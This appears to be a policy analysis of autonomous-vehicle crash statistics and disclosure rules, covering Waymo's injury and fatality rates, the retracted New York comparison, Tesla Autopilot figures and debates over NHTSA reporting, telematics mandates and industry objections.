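Based on the better-matched rate, Waymo has had a third as many fatal crashes as expected, but the 95% range is still wide, from 96% fewer to 21% more. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities. Wansley and Smith's conclusion therefore still holds with more miles and a better benchmark, though the evidence now somewhat favors Waymo.

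A single crash can still change the result noticeably. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into the path of an unoccupied Waymo, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026; Alvarez, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026). Adding this third crash, but not the miles driven since June, would raise the 6% to about 15%.

### The New York dispute

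In a New York report in July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans drew a much less favorable conclusion from the same small number of serious crashes. They argued that robotaxis should be compared with the professional drivers they would replace. They found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*.

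A City Journal critique pointed out that the second figure rested on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, against 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion. Two of the three Waymo crashes were the ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Even if the for-hire rate were known exactly, three crashes would give a 95% range for Waymo's rate of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 times the for-hire rate. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, and it acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable.

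City Journal also argued that the report had used two definitions of a serious injury. For all New York traffic, the report counted about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. For the for-hire fleet, it counted 16 such crashes, 15 of them fatal. The city's taxi data probably include only critical injuries, which are life-threatening or likely to cause long-term impairment. Otherwise, the fleet figures would mean that professional drivers almost never seriously hurt anyone without killing someone.

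City Journal calculated that if for-hire vehicles had the citywide ratio, they would have had about 190 such crashes and a rate eight times Waymo's. That estimate is rough too. Waymo's own ratio, three to two, is not a usable basis for prediction.

The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The claim of 1.5 times should therefore be disregarded. The retraction also seems to cover the favorable injury comparison. On Open Plans' page for the report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, the researchers call Waymo's preliminary record encouraging but the sample insufficient.

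Their question about professional drivers is still a good one. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with such drivers across a wide range of outcomes, and the comparison with Uber in San Francisco was small and early.

Schwartz raised a broader objection in Streetsblog NYC (2026), likening Waymo to a rookie hitter who claims a .400 average after one game, since its miles are a tiny fraction of the miles Americans drive. That fraction matters little, because the precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Waymo has had about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected from its benchmark, and chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Schwartz's caution is fair for deaths, where the comparison is two against six.

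### More driving could offset safer driving

David Zipper, who writes for Bloomberg and questions the industry's safety claims, raises a risk that crash rates per mile don't measure. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes him arguing that if robotaxis lead people to take more car trips or abandon transit, total crashes could rise even if each mile is safer.

The New York report estimated that serving the same ride-hail trips with robotaxis would add about 15% to the mileage, because robotaxis drive farther without passengers. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the drivers they replace, injury crashes would still fall by 79%. Total injury crashes would rise only if fewer than about 18% of robotaxi miles replaced human driving, with the rest coming from new trips or from people who would otherwise have walked or taken the train. That could happen in a neighborhood with good transit,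 but it seems unlikely in most American cities.

### Driver assistance

For Level 2 systems, the comparison is between a person driving with the system on and a person driving without it. Drivers choose when to use the system, and they tend to use it on freeways, where crashes are rarer anyway. They may also take over when the road gets difficult, so the hardest miles are counted as driving without the system.

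An invented example shows how much differences in road type can distort a comparison of crash rates. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If 90% of the miles with the system on are on freeways, the crash rate with it on is 1.2 per million miles. If 40% of the miles with it off are on freeways, the rate with it off is 2.2. The system appears to prevent 45% of crashes, although it prevents none.

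Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, found a similar effect in Tesla's published figures. In those figures, Tesla's cars crashed 43% less often with Autopilot on than with only their active safety features. After Goodall adjusted for the types of road, the difference fell to 10%. The rest could reflect who was driving and when they chose to use the system.

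## What Wansley would have companies disclose

In his 2024 article, Wansley proposes that regulators require telematics in all new vehicles, mandate "universal crash reporting", and use recalls to make developers of unreasonably risky systems restrict where those systems operate until the software is safer. The proposals depend on one another. A car with telematics can transmit crash data to its maker, NHTSA can find patterns in the maker's reports, and the maker can then send an update that keeps the system off the roads where it fails.

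### Telematics in all new vehicles

The telematics requirement addresses uneven crash detection, which makes crash counts misleading. If every car could send the same signal, a company's count would depend less on how closely it monitored its cars.

The equipment alone would not be enough. Ford's cars were already sending data at the time of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024, but Ford had not set up its data programs to pick out reportable crashes. A useful rule would have to specify what the car sends, at a minimum whether an air bag deployed and whether a driving system was on in the previous 30 seconds. Even then, the data would not show whether someone went to hospital, and hitting a cyclist may not set off an air bag, so makers would still need police reports and complaints to learn of those crashes.

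A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so a maker can avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, even while it collects other data to improve its product. When NHTSA sought to renew the order, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization that tests cars, suggested requiring any maker technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes. That rule could cover cars already on the road, but it would also give makers a reason to leave the monitoring capability out of new ones, which Wansley's mandate would not allow.

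NHTSA kept its definition of notice. The agency points out in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the definition is not limited to telematics, but it still doesn't cover crashes that a maker never hears of.

Better detection would also disrupt the statistics for a while. In the earlier invented example, Maker B had 200 crashes and learned of 20% of them. If telematics raised that share to 90%, B's reports would rise from 40 to 180 even though its cars drove no worse.

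A telematics mandate would probably require a new safety standard, and NHTSA sets standards slowly. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Wansley and Smith note that the agency finds it easier to investigate and seek recalls than to make rules. Wansley's objection to standards is weak here, because engineers can test in a laboratory whether a car transmits a signal. The average American vehicle is more than twelve years old, so a rule for new vehicles would take many years to reach most of the fleet. It would reach cars with driver assistance sooner, since they are mostly newer.

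### Universal crash reporting

The effect of the second proposal depends on what "universal" covers, which the article's abstract does not specify. A narrow version would cover every crash of a vehicle with driving automation, mainly adding the less serious Level 2 crashes that makers don't have to report now. A wide version would also include conventional vehicles. Wansley wants telematics in all new vehicles, which would make the wide version at least technically possible.

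The wide version, which would cover conventional cars, would do far more for comparisons with human drivers. Researchers now take the human benchmark from police records, which miss about a third of injury crashes. If air bag deployments in conventional cars were reported the same way as those in robotaxis, researchers could compare the two directly, without correcting for missing reports.

Better disclosure would help researchers even more in evaluating driver assistance. NHTSA now receives reports of crashes with a Level 2 system on, but not of crashes in the same models with the system off. If companies also reported those crashes, and the miles driven with the system on and off, researchers could compare the two crash rates for the same model on the same kind of road. The result would still partly reflect which drivers use the system and when they switch it on.

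Wansley does not list mileage reporting among his three proposals, although equipment that sends "safety data" could send mileage too. Without mileage, universal reporting would produce higher crash counts but no way to calculate crash rates.

NHTSA estimates that a company spends two hours and about $253 in labor on each report, and that an agency analyst takes about 15 minutes to review most of them. At those rates, a million reports a year would cost companies about $250 million and take NHTSA staff some 250,000 hours to review. Universal reporting would therefore be practical only if cars filled in most of the fields automatically. Most reports would then lack the written narratives that help analysts notice repeated mistakes. To address this, NHTSA could ask for narratives only when a driving automation system was on.

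NHTSA has broad legal power to demand reports. The Safety Act lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", and the agency relies on that provision for the order. But it justifies the order by the need to find defects in new technology, and that reason would be harder to give for collecting reports on ordinary cars to build a benchmark. Wansley and Smith cite a federal advisory committee that argued in 2024 for recording incidents in conventional driving to the same standard as those in automated driving, but conceded that this might not be politically viable.

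Privacy is another objection, and a stronger one for private cars than for fleets. A robotaxi company's mileage reveals little about any one person, but a continuous record of a private car's location shows where its owner lives and works. A single message sent after a serious crash reveals much less, often no more than a police report would. Wansley and Smith consider limiting how companies use robotaxi sensor data, because companies could use or share it for surveillance. Mandatory telematics in private cars would need limits at least as strict.

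### Recalls that restrict where a system works

Wansley's third proposal addresses the danger that remains while a company improves its software. In many recalls, drivers can keep using the system everywhere, and the public relies on the update to make it safe. Wansley would have NHTSA use the recall to bar the system from roads where it creates an unreasonable risk. The company could restore it there once it developed safer code.

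He criticized Tesla's December 2023 recall for not doing this, calling it "a missed opportunity" in The Washington Post's *Recalling Almost Every Tesla in America Won’t Fix Safety Issues, Experts Say* (2023). He had yet to see an argument for letting people use Autopilot on roads that could have cross traffic, where many of the crashes were happening.

NHTSA had reviewed more than 900 crashes involving Autopilot, according to The Washington Post. The agency found that the controls on Autosteer, the steering feature, might not prevent misuse, including use on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manuals said that Autosteer was for controlled-access highways without cross traffic. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's findings, but it agreed to send two million cars an update meant to keep drivers more attentive. Drivers could still turn on Autopilot on roads the manual excluded.

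Tesla has said it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer these features to more consumers. That argument justifies using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic only if the system makes driving on those roads safer. Tesla's published crash figures don't show that it does, and most of the advantage they do show disappeared when Goodall adjusted for road type. Tesla is in the best position to compare driving with and without Autopilot on each kind of road, and it would have a strong reason to publish that comparison if NHTSA restricted the system first.

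In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla how it had developed the update. Investigators were concerned that the update had not worked, citing 20 crashes that Tesla had reported (Fortune, 2024). Crash reports can thus help NHTSA check a remedy as well as find a defect. Limiting the system to certain roads would be easier to check than a warning, because even one crash with the system on, on a road where the software should have blocked it, would reveal a failure.

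Confining a system to certain roads won't address every defect. Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling at high speed, so a lower maximum speed would have been the more useful restriction.

### Trade secrets and crash reports

In early 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to keep safety information secret. Someone had filed a public records request for Waymo's application to deploy driverless cars, including its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions, according to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets, and Waymo also blacked out some of the DMV's own questions. When the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo it would release the full text unless the company got a court order.

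The withheld passages covered how the cars handle certain conditions, how their emergency backup works, and how Waymo assesses collisions and corrects their causes. Waymo argued that competitors could learn from these passages. Wansley thought some of the information might not be widely known and might be valuable to competitors, but doubted that all of it qualified as a trade secret, according to CleanTechnica (2022).

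A judge ruled for Waymo that February, citing the company's detailed declarations about why it needed the redactions. The requester never tried to join the case, which appears to have been a key factor, according to Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022). The ruling is weak evidence against Wansley's doubts because the requester never contested the declarations in court.

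Wansley's remedy was to require crash reports. A report can show the public what a car did on the street without revealing the company's engineering analysis. Outsiders would not learn how Waymo decides that a problem is fixed, but they could see whether the same kind of crash happens again.

For this to work, the form has to ask the right questions. Wansley pointed out that if a safety driver was in control when a test vehicle crashed in California, the company did not have to say whether the driver had taken over moments earlier. If the software steered toward a cyclist and the driver grabbed the wheel one second too late, the crash could look like an ordinary human error on the form.

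The federal order avoids that problem with its 30-second window, but the public data show only that a system was on at some point in that window. No field gives the level of automation in use just before impact, and IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to add one. Its researchers had to exclude some records because a person had been driving the vehicle. Analysts need to know both whether the system was on at impact and whether it had been on shortly before.

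California's forms are also less useful when a company does not have to file one. The DMV told The Frisc that state rules had not required Waymo to submit crash reports for incidents involving a cat and a dog.

### What companies may still redact

A similar dispute has since arisen over federal crash reports. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still sees the full report, so these redactions limit only what outside researchers and the public can see.

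Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that companies should rarely be able to treat information about a crash on a public road as confidential. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and questions why they are allowed to remove road names that other federal crash databases include.

Wansley's reasoning in the Waymo case would support treating the three fields differently. Witnesses and police may already know much of what a narrative describes, so a company would struggle to show that all of it is secret. Competitors could learn something about the pace of development from a software version, but without it, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer or less safe. The design domain field is especially relevant to Wansley's third proposal, since it could show that crashes happen where a system was never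 meant to operate.

### Proposals centered on mileage

Other proposals start with mileage, the missing denominator for crash rates. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues urge developers to publish their mileage whether or not a government requires it. They work for Waymo, which they believe is the only company to have released both mileage and crash data for its deployed fleet.

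Wansley argues that companies should disclose more than their total miles, because some miles are much riskier than others. In one San Francisco deployment, the early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for comparable driving was over 30% above the county average. A company that shifts its driving to riskier areas in this way could have more crashes per mile even if its software has improved.

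Detailed location data can expose individual trips, so Waymo publishes its mileage as totals for small cells on a map. Researchers can match those totals to local crash rates without seeing where any one passenger went. The same method could reduce the privacy problem with private cars, as long as each cell contained enough vehicles to hide individual owners.

Scanlon and colleagues also want companies to publish their benchmarks before the results come in. Otherwise a company with plenty of data could try many comparisons and report only the flattering ones. They also discuss reporting results for each software version, which could reveal a bad update that an all-time average would hide. But a new version may not drive enough miles to give a reliable answer before the next one replaces it.

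Voluntary publication benefits companies with good records but lets those with poor ones stay silent. IIHS would avoid this by requiring every fleet to report monthly mileage by location in a standard form. It also wants one up-to-date record for each crash, and injury and crash codes that match police data. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage.

*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon 2026), a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes two levels of access to data. The public would see a dashboard of miles driven and incidents per million miles, broken down by conditions such as road type. Regulators and approved researchers could use a more detailed database. Companies would also report monthly or quarterly totals of hard braking, blocked intersections and similar events. Any company that exceeded a set threshold would have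 to meet stricter reporting requirements.

This plan would make robotaxi companies easier to compare, and restricted access could protect real trade secrets without hiding them from regulators. But the plan covers only vehicles that need no human operator, so it would not fix the uneven reporting of Level 2 crashes. Fung and colleagues also treat California's collision reports as a model, although Koopman found that the state did not require these reports for vehicles in commercial deployment.

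Under the mileage proposals, the data would show whether a fleet crashes more often than human drivers do. NHTSA could not learn from it why a car changed lanes into another vehicle, and publishing it would not make a company restrict its software. Wansley's plan does more to help NHTSA find and contain a failure, but it would need a mileage requirement to show how often failures happen.

### The industry's objections

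The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for carmakers, suppliers and automated vehicle developers, opposes continuing the order in its current form. It argues that the data lack context because NHTSA does not adjust them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This criticism of the counts is fair, but none of the group's recommended changes would add mileage data.

The Alliance's argument about burden is stronger. NHTSA estimates that reporting costs about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $23,000 for each of the 106 named companies. The Alliance objects that this estimate covers only the reports companies file. To find those crashes, makers have to review every crash they hear about and recheck unclear cases as new information arrives. From 2018 to 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules, many of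 them unrelated to driver assistance. But even if the true cost were ten times NHTSA's estimate, it would be only $24 million a year across the industry. Telematics that recorded whether a system was on could also make much of this checking unnecessary.

The Alliance wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports altogether, arguing that early-warning reports and owners' complaints would be enough. Those sources do not reliably identify the vehicles or show whether the Level 2 system was on. NHTSA answered that Level 2 reports had already informed many investigations.

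Two of the group's smaller requests would also deprive NHTSA of useful information. One would shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with an international rule. If a driver took control ten seconds before a crash, the company would no longer have to report it, even if the system had created the danger. The other would end reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Since 2025, companies have had to report those crashes only if the automated vehicle was alone or struck something, and these are the minor crashes most likely to reveal its own mistakes.

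The Alliance would support a national database if the law barred states and cities from imposing their own reporting requirements. Fung and colleagues likewise want one federal standard to replace the state rules. A single standard would make the data easier to compare, but if it were weak, states could no longer require more.

### Starting with fleets

Wansley and Smith make a political argument for acting early. Robotaxis belong to a few companies, which can follow complicated rules more easily than tens of millions of private owners can and have fewer votes. About 92% of American households have a vehicle, so a new duty on ordinary drivers would meet much wider resistance. Wansley and Smith expect new requirements to become harder to impose if automated driving becomes common and popular, just as cities had difficulty regulating Uber after it had grown.

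This reasoning suggests that NHTSA could require mileage and fuller crash reports from robotaxi fleets first, because those companies already monitor their cars closely. Wansley's 2024 list instead begins with all new vehicles. Consumer Reports found public support for at least the crash reports, with 89% of the 2,228 adults in its January 2026 survey saying that self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents.

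Requiring disclosure for driver assistance may no longer be easy. The Alliance says that a hands-on form of Level 2 was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. It cites this growth as a reason to end Level 2 reporting, and argues that reporting on this scale should come from a formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment. NHTSA's plan to make the order a permanent regulation would provide that process and reopen the question of which vehicles and crashes companies must report.
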